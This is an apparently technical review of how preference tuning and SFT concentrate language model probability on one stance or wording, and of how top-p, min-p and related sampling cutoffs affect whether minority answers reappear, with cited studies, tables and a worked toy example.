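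Averaging entropy over tokens can also hide a change in stance. Suppose one token decides the stance of a 200-token essay, and tuning moves that token from 50/50 to 98/2 but changes nothing else. The total entropy falls by about 0.6 nats, or 0.003 per token, and the branching factor drops by 0.3%. Halving the branching factor would require the total to fall by about 139 nats. Reductions of two to five times must therefore come almost entirely from other choices, such as the opening, format and phrasing. The branching factor could fall sharply because a model lost most of its wordings, even if it still split evenly between yes and no, and would barely change if the model kept its wordings but lost one side of the argument.

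Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an average branching factor doesn't show where in a text the model has choices, and that it counts two wordings of one claim as two outcomes. They illustrate the first problem with two imaginary models that write two-token texts. One chooses between two tokens at each step, and the other chooses among four at the first step and has no choice at the second. Both have a branching factor of 2.

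### One-word answers

Asking for very short answers removes most of the averaging. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 105 language models 96 requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", normally eight times each and at a requested temperature of 1.0. "Oak" made up 95% of the tree answers. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single word made up at least 80% of the answers. Even when asked to pick any word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

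People's answers vary much more than the models' do. For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with American undergraduates who listed examples in a study from around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers.

These shares reflect both agreement between models and the narrow range of each model's own answers. Repeating the questions helps separate the two. DeepSeek's V3-0324 gave the same word all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, but the later V3.2, which descends from the same base model, did so in only 7. The amount of narrowing evidently depends on the training recipe. Sampling settings may also play a part, because the requested temperature isn't always applied. For 47 of the 105 models, requesting a temperature of 0 didn't reduce the variation.

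For open models with published checkpoints, Parikh asked every question 20 times at each training stage and calculated the entropy of the answers. The table gives the average for each category, in bits. Reinforcement learning comes after DPO in all three models.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
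| Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

SFT accounts for most of the fall in entropy in every row, and Tülu's final stage raises entropy slightly. The entropy of twenty answers can't exceed 4.32 bits, so the base models' true values are probably higher than those shown.

Some of that first drop comes from counting a base model's failures to answer the question as varied answers, rather than from preferences among trees or tools. To avoid this, Parikh compared the probabilities that each model assigned to about six popular answers per category, without sampling. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance, and SFT didn't raise that share. In the largest model, SFT did raise the favourite's share of the total probability for those answers, from 44% to 58%. That is a much smaller change than the fall from 3.19 to 1.35 bits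 suggests.

Later tuning stages can partly reverse the effect of earlier ones. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts at picking a word. After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%, but DPO cut it to 7% and reinforcement learning to 2%.

Other work on arbitrary choices points in the same direction. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), the tuned model picked numbers less evenly than its base model in all 15 pairs tested. But nobody has a stake in which tree a model names, so raters have little reason to reject an answer for naming a birch. The census is good evidence that training narrows choices between equally acceptable answers, but opinion surveys are a better way to study whether it narrows choices between opposed opinions by the same amount.

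### Option probabilities in opinion surveys

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research Center surveys and put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They read each model's probability for each option letter, ignored all other tokens, excluded the refusal option and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Because this method needs neither sampling nor a cutoff, it can in principle distinguish an option with a 1% probability from one with a one-in-a-million probability.

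The most heavily tuned model in the set, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically gave more than 99% of its probability to one option. On a question with two options, that is an entropy below about 0.08 bits. The model gave a probability above 99% to approving of Joe Biden, a level of agreement that no large group of Americans has about anyone. Its similarity to political moderates was 0.705 (1 means identical answer distributions), compared with 0.792 for the base model davinci.

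Santurkar and colleagues then asked whether text-davinci-003 held unusual opinions or exaggerated common ones. They sharpened each group's survey answers as a low temperature would, putting nearly all the probability on the group's most common answer. The model's answers came close to these sharpened versions of liberal and moderate opinion. The formula for the tuned optimum would produce this pattern, because raising the raters' odds to the power $1/\beta$ is the same as sampling from the raters' split at a temperature of $\beta$. The match is only suggestive, because OpenAI hadn't published who rated this model's answers or the details of its training. AI21's tuned model, in contrast, behaved much like the base models.

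Two papers make similar comparisons with open models. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) measures the distance between a model's option probabilities and people's answers. For Llama 2 7B, the distance rose from 0.173 in the base model to 0.308 in the chat version on one set of questions, and from 0.206 to 0.383 on another. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports that similarity to human answers fell from 0.765 for the Llama 3 base model to 0.613 for its instruction-tuned version.

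Both results are compatible with a collapse onto one stance, but distance from human opinion doesn't measure entropy, since a model can be far from the public because it is too certain or because it leans the wrong way. The Llama 2 comparison is further complicated because the chat model put high probability on a particular token, such as "A". If a model favours the letter A whatever it stands for, its low entropy reflects a preference for a label rather than an opinion. Shuffling the options exposes this problem, and Santurkar and colleagues did this to check their own results.

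Tuned models also appear certain when their answers are sampled repeatedly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), 57 of 100 combinations of opinion question and persona produced the same answer in all 50 attempts. However, 50 attempts would often miss an answer with a 1% probability.

### Matched checkpoints on opinion questions

Researchers could settle the matter by measuring the same model's option probabilities on contested questions as a base model, after SFT and after DPO. Very little work of this kind exists, and no published study appears to report all three stages for a widely used chat model.

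Some studies track which side a model favours as training proceeds. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) finds that the policy stances of OLMo checkpoints correlate strongly (0.91 to 0.96) with those in the documents used at the same stage. *Value Drifts* (2025) finds that SFT largely sets a model's stances, and that preference tuning on widely used datasets then changes them little. Preference tuning did override those stances when the researchers built artificial preference pairs with a wide gap in values. Neither result shows how much probability the less favoured side keeps, but *Value Drifts* is another reason to examine SFT as well as preference tuning.

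The closest thing to the missing table comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They tuned three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters themselves, so they knew which opinions were in the tuning data. They chose OpinionQA questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They rewrote each training question in 25 ways and varied the share of examples that favoured one group's answer from 0% to 100%. Every model went through SFT. Some then went through DPO, some through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and some through both. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores several sampled answers against one another.

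To measure how concentrated the answers were, they calculated the entropy $H$ over the $k$ answer options and converted it to a confidence score,

$$C=1-\frac{H}{\log k},$$

which is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. The next table shows the average scores when the training examples at every stage were split evenly between the two groups. The last column translates each score into a split between two options, to give a sense of scale, although some of the questions had up to five.

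| Training | Confidence | Equivalent two-way split |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | below 0.25 | more even than 79/21 |
| SFT, then GRPO | about 0.5 | 89/11 |
| SFT, then DPO | about 0.7 | 95/5 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | nearly 0.8 | about 97/3 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | above 0.9 | more lopsided than 98.7/1.3 |

After SFT on balanced examples, both answers kept a substantial share of the probability. Adding DPO on equally balanced examples reduced the less preferred answer's share to about 5%. This is the most direct evidence available that preference tuning makes the less preferred answer less likely, beyond any narrowing at SFT.

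An exact tie among raters should leave the SFT model's odds unchanged, so the theory doesn't obviously predict that. One possible explanation is that the ties weren't exact, since twenty-five wordings of a question can't divide evenly between two answers. Liu and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$, at which a 15/10 split already gives optimal odds of 58 to 1. If chance decided which wordings favoured which group, about four in ten questions would have a split of 15/10 or more uneven. SFT would roughly reproduce such a split, while DPO would magnify it. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it wouldn't account for the effect of GRPO, which they ran without a KL penalty. Confidence after SFT and GRPO varied widely, from 0.26 for the Qwen model and 0.37 for the Llama model to near 1 for the OLMo model.

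When all the training examples favoured the same group, confidence was nearly 1 after SFT alone. A model whose example answers always take one side of a question can therefore lose the other side before preference tuning begins.

A model can also look balanced when only its top answers are counted, even if it is nearly certain on each question. After SFT and DPO on evenly split examples about party politics, the Llama model's top answer matched the Democratic majority on 53% of the questions where it matched either party, and the Republican majority on the other 47%. Yet given the confidence scores above, a user who repeated any one question would usually get the same side every time. The training path with the highest confidence in the table, DPO followed by GRPO, also exaggerated a lopsided training mix the least when Liu and colleagues counted top answers.

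These experiments used small models and artificial data consisting only of opinion questions, while ordinary preference data mostly covers other things. They also don't provide a usable baseline for comparison with base models, because all three base models chose the first option listed on 95% to 100% of the questions before any training. This response to option order casts some doubt on any claim about a base model's stances that rests on option letters alone.

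The scores in the table come from models that answered immediately. When Liu and colleagues trained the models to write out their reasoning before choosing, confidence in the final option stayed near 1 whatever the mix of opinions in the training data, even after SFT on balanced examples. They measured this confidence after a single chain of reasoning, which the model wrote by always taking the most likely token. The model had already argued for one answer before it reached the option number, so its near-certain choice doesn't rule out that another chain would have led to the other answer.

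## Where an answer commits to a position, and why more wordings are not more positions

In a forced-choice answer, a single token decides the stance. A free-text answer on compulsory voting may run to 200 tokens, most of which affect only the wording. Whether a wider cutoff can bring back "no" therefore depends on which tokens decide the stance and how many of the alternatives merely rephrase the same stance.

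### How a free-text answer comes to hold a stance

Before the toy model writes anything, the stance mass of no is 2%. The same calculation works partway through an answer, counting only continuations of the text so far. If $y_{<t}$ is that text and $w$ is the next token, the chance that the finished answer argues for no is

$$M(\text{no}\mid x,y_{<t})=\sum_w P(w\mid x,y_{<t})\,M(\text{no}\mid x,y_{<t},w).$$

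The chance that an answer ends up taking a given position is the average of that chance after each possible next token, weighted by the token's probability. Suppose an answer that opens with "Compulsory voting" has a 2% chance of ending up against it. The next word is "violates" 1.5% of the time, which always leads to an answer against, and any other word leaves a 0.5% chance. The average is 0.015 × 1 + 0.985 × 0.005, or about 2%. Drawing "strengthens" lowers the chance from 2% to 0.5%, while drawing "violates" raises it to 100%.

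At most points in an answer, every likely next token leaves the probability of ending up at "no" about the same, so sampling changes only the wording. The exceptions are stance-deciding tokens, which shift that probability. An answer may contain several of these, or none that matter in practice. If the model starts with a 98% chance of "yes" and none of the likely tokens changes that much, the prompt and training have almost settled the stance before the first word.

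### Forking tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* that some tokens act as forks, where drawing a different likely token changes the outcome of the whole text. In their example, a model has to name the British head of state. If it first writes that the current year is 2021, it names Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, it names King Charles. The word problem about football gear contains the same kind of fork, since writing 30 instead of 20 led to a different total.

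To look for forks, they had GPT-3.5 write an answer and recorded the token probabilities at each position. At every position, they then substituted each alternative token with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from there. A second model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, extracted the final answer from each continuation. They combined these results to estimate how likely each final answer was at each point in the text, which is the quantity in the formula above with final answers in place of stances. They used a statistical model to look for positions where these probabilities changed abruptly. Analyzing a single answer took about a million tokens, so they tested only about 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

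| Task | What GPT-3.5 had to do | Answers with an abrupt change |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | solve a simple yes-or-no puzzle | 0% |
| StoryCloze | write a story with one of two given endings | 7% |
| GSM8k | solve a mathematical word problem | 27% |
| AQuA | solve a multiple-choice word problem | 30% |
| HotpotQA | answer a question by combining several facts | 32% |
| MMLU | answer a multiple-choice exam question | 43% |
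| LastLetter | join the last letters of four names | 63% |

In one HotpotQA answer, the model had to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, stayed the most likely outcome until the model wrote "Mia". After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Confidence in the final answer rose from about 40% at the first token to close to 100% at the last. Less obvious tokens also changed the likely answer. In a problem about electricity costs, writing an opening bracket instead of the word "by" changed the most likely answer from $504 to $3,528.

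This is good evidence that an outcome can depend on one token, and that a model's certainty at the end of a text is a poor guide to how open the question was at the start. It is weaker evidence about stances, because none of the tasks asked for an opinion. The closest task was story writing, where the text is free and has two possible endings, and only 7% of those answers changed abruptly. Across all tasks, most of the answers without an abrupt change favoured one outcome throughout. A tuned model that gives "yes" a 98% probability from the first word would look much the same.

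In the toy model, "No" has a probability of 1%, which is below the 5% threshold, so the method would never try it. Resampling of this kind finds forks between continuations that are both fairly likely, but it can miss a suppressed stance, which may start with a token below the threshold.

Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that an answer finishes without sampling a token that would substantially shift the outcome. The averages ranged from 13% to 33% across tasks, which would make large shifts very common. However, they weighted each sampled continuation by its probability, even though sampling had already favoured the probable ones. A few continuations could therefore dominate a batch of 30 and make the outcomes look less stable than they are. CoinFlip gives reason to doubt the estimates, because it scored 20% on this measure but showed no abrupt changes in the other analysis.

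### How the text narrows as it goes on

The branching factor, or average number of plausible next tokens, tends to fall over the course of an answer. Yang and colleagues asked whether preference tuning or token-by-token generation causes this fall. They found that the branching factor also fell when the prompt was a string of random tokens, which offers no argument to develop or position to defend.

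Yang and colleagues tested this by replacing the first part of a model's text with an equally long block of random tokens and letting the model continue. In both base and tuned models, the branching factor rose sharply at the point of the swap, then fell again as the model added more of its own text. They conclude that a model narrows its own choices by conditioning on what it has already written, and that tuning lowers the branching factor overall and makes its early decline steeper. They describe the decline as a general tendency, with local increases.

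Less artificial surprises also widen the distribution. In another test, a model with a task and a partly completed plan received a progress update. An update that invalidated part of the plan raised the branching factor more than one that reported progress as expected, though the effect was smaller in heavily tuned models. Yang and colleagues regard unexpected content as a local remedy because the model soon narrows again. On a contested question, the wider set of possible next words may also include none that lead to the other side.

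Yang and colleagues also cut off exam answers at the 25th or the 200th token and sampled new endings. The answers came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Accuracy dropped at both points, and more sharply at the later one. They interpret this as a sign that the model has committed to a path, and recommend sampling alternatives early in the text.

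If the first part of a text is an ordinary sample from the model, and the same model generates the new ending under the same settings, the combined text has the same distribution as any other sample, so its average accuracy should also be the same. The drop in accuracy must come from some other difference, such as how the researchers selected the answers to cut or which sampler settings they used for the new endings, so it is weak evidence about commitment.

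The advice to branch early still holds for stances because it follows from the formula above. In the toy model, a user who keeps the opening words "Compulsory voting strengthens" and regenerates the rest would get an argument against compulsory voting once in 200 attempts, compared with once in 50 when regenerating the whole answer.

An opening can also narrow what a base model writes. Yang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model write most of a text, but a much smaller tuned version supplied a single word whenever the base model's top candidate had a low probability. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor dropped soon afterwards. They suggest that tuning works largely by favouring opening words such as "Sure", which lead to predictable text that the base model could already produce. If so, an opening "Yes" could similarly narrow the answer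 to a contested question, although they tested general instructions and exam questions, not opinions.

### Many openings, one stance

The toy model has only five possible first words, but a real model can start the same argument in many more ways. A more realistic version keeps "Yes" at 64%, "Compulsory" at 20% and "No" at 1%, but divides the 15% that belonged to "Voting" and "It" equally among twelve words, giving each 1.25%. These might include "I" (as in "I think it should"), "Voting" (as in "Voting is a duty"), "Democracy", "Absolutely", "Citizens" and "Making". As before, 4% of the answers that start with any of these twelve words end up against compulsory voting, so the stance mass of no is still 2%.

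Now apply a top-p cutoff to the first word only. The next table compares a narrow setting with a wide one.

| | Top-p 0.8 | Top-p 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| First words that remain | 2 | 14 |
| Effective number of first words | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| Is "No" among them? | no | no |
| Answers that argue for no | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The wider cutoff lets in a dozen new words and doubles the effective number of openings, so a user who reads ten answers would see more variety. But 96% of the answers that begin with each new word still argue for yes, and the cutoff still excludes the one word that reliably leads to no. The share of answers for no rises by half a percentage point, and it would rise by less in practice because the cutoff also applies to later words such as "violates".

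Entropy separates the two kinds of variety. Every answer $y$ has exactly one stance $s$, so the total entropy of the answers splits into two parts:

$$H(y)=H(s)+H(y\mid s).$$

An answer's total entropy is the uncertainty about its stance plus the uncertainty about its wording once the stance is fixed. With two stances, the uncertainty about stance is at most 1 bit. A 200-token answer with a branching factor of 1.2, which is low even for a tuned model, has a total entropy of about 53 bits. At least about 52 of those bits concern wording, even if the model is evenly split between yes and no. Sampler settings that increase total entropy can therefore add far more variety in wording than in stance.

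The branching factor can even rank two distributions in the wrong order for this purpose. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an even split between two near-synonyms has a branching factor of 2, while a 99/1 split whose rare token leads to a completely different continuation has a branching factor barely above 1.

### When the favoured answer is an overview

Tuned models often set out the arguments on both sides without taking one, which adds a third category to yes and no. Suppose a model gives a neutral overview 90% of the time, argues for yes 8% of the time and argues for no 2%. Both yes and no are then minority positions. The overview can begin "There are arguments on both sides", "Supporters say" or "Countries differ on this", and a wider cutoff adds more ways to begin it.

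Whether such a model has lost a position depends on what the user wants. A user who wants to know the case against compulsory voting will find it in nearly every answer, but one who wants an essay arguing that case will rarely get it. Yang and colleagues cite Lake, Choi and Durrett, who found that tuning reduces diversity by gathering information into longer, more standardised answers, and argued that useful behaviour of the base model survives this. If so, fifty answers from a base model might contain the same arguments as one from the tuned model, and comparing answers with each other would show a large loss of diversity even though no argument had disappeared. An overview can still leave an argument out, or give one side three paragraphs and the other a sentence.

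Overviews also move the token that decides the stance from the start of the text to near the end. After listing the arguments, a model can stop or add a sentence that starts with "On balance", and the opening doesn't show which it will do or which side it will favor. Researchers who measure stances have to decide whether an overview with a mild closing preference counts as neutral, and that decision can change how one-sided the model appears.

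### Less variety of meaning, more variety of words

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* contains the most detailed comparison of variety in wording with variety in meaning. The researchers tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3: the base model, three stages each of the Think and Instruct lines, and six RL-Zero models, which were trained from the base model by reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO. Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from code and mathematics to stories and contested topics. For the Think models, the researchers removed the written-out reasoning and compared only the final answers.

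The researchers measured lexical diversity by counting distinct words and phrases, with a correction for length. To measure semantic diversity, they used a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaged the distances between the lists for answers to the same prompt. Across all tasks, this distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. Lexical diversity generally held steady or rose. On story writing, Think's lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

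The task closest to contested opinions is PRISM, a set of conversations that the researchers use to test for a range of perspectives. The table shows the final model of each line. The effective number of answers, which can be at most 16, is another measure of semantic variety.

| Model | Lexical diversity | Semantic distance | Effective number of answers | Contradiction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
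| Base | 0.24 | 0.408 | 4.6 | 1.09 |
| Think | 0.74 | 0.091 | 1.6 | 1.04 |
| Instruct | 0.70 | 0.090 | 1.6 | 0.95 |
| RL-Zero (six models) | 0.35–0.44 | 0.367–0.400 | 4.2–4.6 | 1.06–1.09 |

Semantic distance fell by 78% from the base model in both Think and Instruct, while lexical diversity roughly tripled, so a reader would see many phrasings of much the same content. Some of the rise in lexical diversity may come from repetition in the base model's answers, which lowers its score, and some of the base model's semantic variety is probably poor quality. A judge model preferred Think's PRISM answers to the base model's 94% of the time. The researchers could separate the loss of wrong answers from a narrowing among right ones for tasks with checkable answers, but contested questions have no such check.

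On PRISM, turning off Think's reasoning raised semantic distance only slightly, from 0.091 to 0.102. The researchers report that this step did not restore diversity on any task, but their own results show the distance doubling on summaries of Reddit posts, from 0.161 to 0.323.

The contradiction score comes closest to measuring stances. A classifier compares pairs of answers, sentence by sentence, and estimates whether one implies or contradicts the other. A score of 1 is neutral, and higher scores mean contradictions outweigh agreement. On PRISM, Think stayed above 1 and Instruct fell below it. The researchers interpret Instruct's score as a loss of variety in both form and stance, but say they can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect a range of positions or incoherence.

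There are three good reasons for that caution. Think also scored 1.12 on story writing, where two stories can contradict each other just by having different plots. The classifier matches sentences by their order in each answer, so in long answers it may often compare sentences on different points. The score also barely changes when a small minority position disappears. In the toy model, with its 98/2 split, only about 4% of pairs of answers take opposite sides. If same-side pairs scored 0.95 and opposite pairs scored the maximum of 2, losing "no" completely would lower the average from 0.99 to 0.95, a drop no bigger than the difference between the base model and Think.

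Semantic distance has a similar weakness. "Compulsory voting strengthens democracy" and "Compulsory voting weakens democracy" share a subject and most of their words, so a general-purpose measure of meaning can place them close together. The researchers acknowledge that a model could score high on all their measures after losing a viewpoint, or appear to have lost diversity while keeping the viewpoints that matter.

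The sampler settings also limit what *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* can show about minority stances. The main comparison sampled every answer at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. When a model chooses between two tokens, these settings exclude the less likely one if its probability is below about 15%, so the tests could miss a stance to which a tuned model still gave a 10% probability.

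The paper's appendix compares these settings, a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, with the ones recommended for the base model, 1.0 and 0.7. The base model's semantic distance was 11% lower at 0.6 and 0.95, and on PRISM it fell from 0.452 to 0.408. That difference is much too small to explain the 78% drop. But the comparison includes only the base model, and it changes temperature and top-p together, in opposite directions. The study did not sample the tuned models at wider settings. The abstract states that inference-time changes alone can't fix the collapse, but the only such change tested on the tuned models was turning off the reasoning.

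### Forced choices and free text

Forced-choice questions avoid most of these problems because the option probabilities need no classifier and no measure of similarity. But they may not measure the stance a user would see in an ordinary answer. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) make this case in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, using the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that asks how far people agree with 62 political statements. Most earlier studies that gave this test to language models forced them to choose one of the options. When Röttger and colleagues let models answer without being forced to choose, the answers were substantially different. Answers also changed with the wording of the instruction that forced a choice and with paraphrases of the statements, and changed again when models could respond in open-ended text.

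A model that gives 99% of its probability to one option letter need not take that side in 99% of its essays. In a forced choice, a model that would normally set out both sides has to pick a letter, and a slight leaning, or a bias toward the letter itself, can then decide the result. Santurkar and colleagues restricted the choice further by excluding the refusal option. An essay's stance also depends on many tokens, each with its own probabilities, while the letter depends on one.

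Free text may keep a stance that has almost disappeared from the option letters in a forced-choice test, for instance through openings like "Voting", or it may lose a stance that is still present there. Forced-choice results are strong evidence of what sampler settings can do to a single-token decision, because the probabilities are exact. Applying those results to essays requires a separate test on free text, with many samples when the stance is rare.

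## What widening top-p or min-p can let in

The effect of a cutoff is easiest to work out when the model must choose between "yes" and "no". If the model starts evenly split and is ideally tuned with $\beta=0.1$, "no" keeps about 1.7% of the probability when 60% of raters prefer "yes", and about one millionth when 80% do.

### When a token gets past the cutoff

Under top-p, token $i$ gets in only if the tokens ranked above it sum to less than $p$:

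$$\sum_{j\ \text{above}\ i}p_j<p.$$

Under min-p, only the token's ratio to the leader matters, and this has to reach $p_{\text{base}}$.

In the 60/40 case, "yes" is the only token ranked above "no", with a probability of 98.3%. Top-p 0.95 therefore keeps only "yes", while top-p 0.99 also keeps "no". "No" is about 0.017 times as probable as "yes", so min-p 0.05 removes it and min-p 0.01 keeps it. In the 80/20 case, keeping "no" would require top-p above about 0.99999905 or min-p below about 0.00000095, which in practice turns the cutoff off.

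With only two candidates, top-p and min-p can work almost identically. Top-p 0.95 keeps the less likely token if it has more than 5%, and min-p 0.05 keeps it if it has at least about 4.8%. With more candidates, the two rules can differ a lot. In the toy model, "No" has 1% and the four other first words share the remaining 99%. Top-p 0.99 excludes "No" because the other four already total 99%, but min-p 0.01 keeps it because the threshold is 0.64%. The reverse happens when one token has 60% and forty others have 1% each. Top-p 0.9 keeps the most likely token and thirty of the others, whereas min-p 0.05 removes all forty because the threshold is 3%.

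When an engine applies several cutoffs, a token has to pass all of them. The llama.cpp defaults include top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05. A user who raises top-p to 0.99 and changes nothing else still won't see the 1.7% answer, because min-p removes it.

### How often the token then appears

A wider cutoff only adds tokens to the set the sampler can draw from. The cutoff doesn't change the relative odds of the tokens it keeps, since the sampler divides all their probabilities by the same total. Under top-p that total is at least $p$, so a token's probability can rise by a factor of at most $1/p$. At $p = 0.95$, a token with a 10% probability could rise to at most about 10.5%.

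The next table shows how often "no" appears in the two cases.

| Setting | 60/40 among raters | 80/20 among raters |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.95 or min-p 0.05 | never | never |
| Top-p 0.99 or min-p 0.01 | 1.7% | never |
| No cutoff | 1.7% | 0.000095% |

If an answer has probability $q$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-q)^n$. For a 95% chance, $n$ has to be at least

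$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)},$$

which is close to $3/q$ when $q$ is small. With no cutoff at all, that comes to about 175 attempts in the 60/40 case and about 3.1 million in the 80/20 case. If each attempt were a 200-token essay, the user would have to generate about 35,000 tokens in the first case and about 630 million in the second.

Once a token has entered, widening further makes it slightly rarer. In the example with forty 1% tokens, the first enters when top-p rises just above 0.6. The kept tokens then total 61%, so it appears 1.6% of the time. As the other 39 enter, its share falls back to 1%.

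In free text, a model can express a very improbable stance without using any very improbable token. Suppose a model answers "no" only if it picks the less likely of two tokens at six points in its answer, each with a probability of 10%. Top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05 both keep all six tokens, so neither cutoff excludes the stance, but it still appears in only one in a million answers ($0.1^6$).

### A limit on what widening can change

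The most that a wider setting can change at one step follows from the way these rules choose tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, point out that top-k, top-p, min-p and most related rules keep the top of the same ranked list and differ only in how far down they go. The narrower setting's tokens are therefore always a subset of the wider setting's. If setting A keeps a total probability of $Z_A$ and the wider setting B keeps $Z_B$, the distance between the two resulting distributions is

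$$\mathrm{TV}=1-\frac{Z_A}{Z_B}.$$

If both settings use the same temperature, this is the total variation distance, the most they can differ in the probability of any outcome.

Top-p 0.95 keeps at least 95% of the probability, so switching it off can change the share of a one-token answer by at most 5 percentage points. For top-p 0.9, the limit is 10 points. Min-p has no such fixed limit. In the example with forty 1% tokens, min-p 0.05 keeps only 60% of the probability, so switching it off can change the share by up to 40 points.

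Widening the cutoff works well when a narrow one is hiding a stance that the model still gives a sizeable probability. Suppose a model gives "yes" 65% and "no" 35%, and a user has set top-p to 0.6. The model answers "yes" every time, and raising top-p to 0.95 brings "no" back to 35%. Widening helps little if tuning has already taken the probability away. In the 60/40 case, a wider cutoff can make the minority answer possible again, but the answer stays rare because tuning has lowered its probability. In the 80/20 case, the minority answer has practically no probability left for a wider cutoff to restore.

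The limit is less useful for long texts, because small differences add up over hundreds of tokens. To measure this, Khanbayov and Kurban ran pairs of samplers on shared random draws, so both produced the same text until a draw landed on a token that only one allowed. With a small Qwen model and school mathematics problems, min-p 0.05 and top-p 0.95 had diverged in 73% of answers after 256 tokens and about 94% after 1,024. Accuracy hardly changed, and across eight pairs of settings the difference was at most 2.4% of the calculated probability of divergence.

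In the toy model with fourteen first words, wider settings likewise let in many new openings but hardly any new answers for "no". The mathematics results are weaker evidence about stances, because different texts tend to reach the same ending when a problem has one correct answer. Some of the divergence also came from text the model wrote after it had answered.

### Why samplers discard the tail

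Switching the cutoff off also lets in words that make a text worse. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why a language model gives such words any probability at all. During training, the penalty for a word that actually occurs grows without limit as the model's probability for it approaches zero. The model therefore hedges by giving every word a little probability. They describe its distribution as a mixture,

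$$P_{\text{model}}=\lambda P_{\text{true}}+(1-\lambda)Q,$$

where $P_{\text{true}}$ is the true distribution of the next word, $Q$ is a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, and $\lambda$ is close to 1. A cutoff is then an attempt to remove $Q$ and keep the words that $P_{\text{true}}$ allows.

By this standard, top-p removes too much when a model is confident. GPT-2 Large gave "Trump" a probability of 96% after the word "Donald", so top-p 0.95 discarded every other continuation. It also gave "is" 96% after "My name", and the same setting discarded "was". Top-p can remove a word with a probability of almost $1-p$. Hewitt and colleagues consider even 1% quite high for one word in a vocabulary of about 50,000, where an even spread would give each word 0.002%. The 1.7% "no" is likewise far too probable to be explained by the model spreading some probability over the whole vocabulary,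 but top-p 0.95 removes it because "yes" alone reaches 95%.

Hewitt and colleagues propose a rule called eta-sampling, which sets a floor under the probability of each word:

$$\eta=\min\left(\epsilon,\ \sqrt{\epsilon}\,e^{-H}\right).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy in natural units, and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.0009. The floor drops when many words are plausible and stays at $\epsilon$ when the model is confident. In their evaluations, people found long documents written with this rule more plausible, and the rule was better at breaking out of repetition. On the forced-choice question, it would keep the 1.7% "no" and remove the one-in-a-million "no", but it wouldn't make the first more frequent than 1.7%.

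*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a condition under which a threshold is certain to remove every invalid token. Suppose the model gives every token at least $e^{-\delta}$ times its true probability. An invalid token has a true probability of zero, so the other tokens' true probabilities sum to 1, and the model gives them at least $e^{-\delta}$ in total. That leaves at most $1-e^{-\delta}$ for the invalid token, so a threshold at this level removes it. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold necessarily removes some valid tokens too.

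Both arguments are about models that imitate text. After preference tuning, a low probability no longer shows that a word is invalid. Suppose that the base model's even split between yes and no was correct for the text it learned from, and that tuning then lowered "no" to 2%. The tuned model now gives "no" one twenty-fifth of its true probability in that text. The guarantee would then require a threshold of $1-1/25$, or 96%, which leaves only "yes".

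### Words that people use and cutoffs remove

Even in ordinary text, common cutoffs remove many words that a person would write. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) checked whether cutoffs applied to a model's predictions would have kept the token the writer chose at each position in 5,261 human-written texts from fiction, Wikipedia and news. Averaged over five open models, top-p 0.6 removed 28.7% of the tokens that people had chosen, top-p 0.9 removed 8.0%, and top-p 0.95 removed 3.9%.

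The share of human choices removed was close to the share of probability removed. So for these texts, the models still assigned probability to the human choices, and a wider cutoff restored those choices roughly in proportion to the probability it restored. At a removal rate of 3.9%, a 200-token text contains about eight tokens that the sampler could not have produced. The removed tokens were disproportionately content words, which can determine a text's stance, though another wording may still express the same position. Garcés Arias and colleagues also caution that rates for single tokens don't show which whole passages a sampler can produce.

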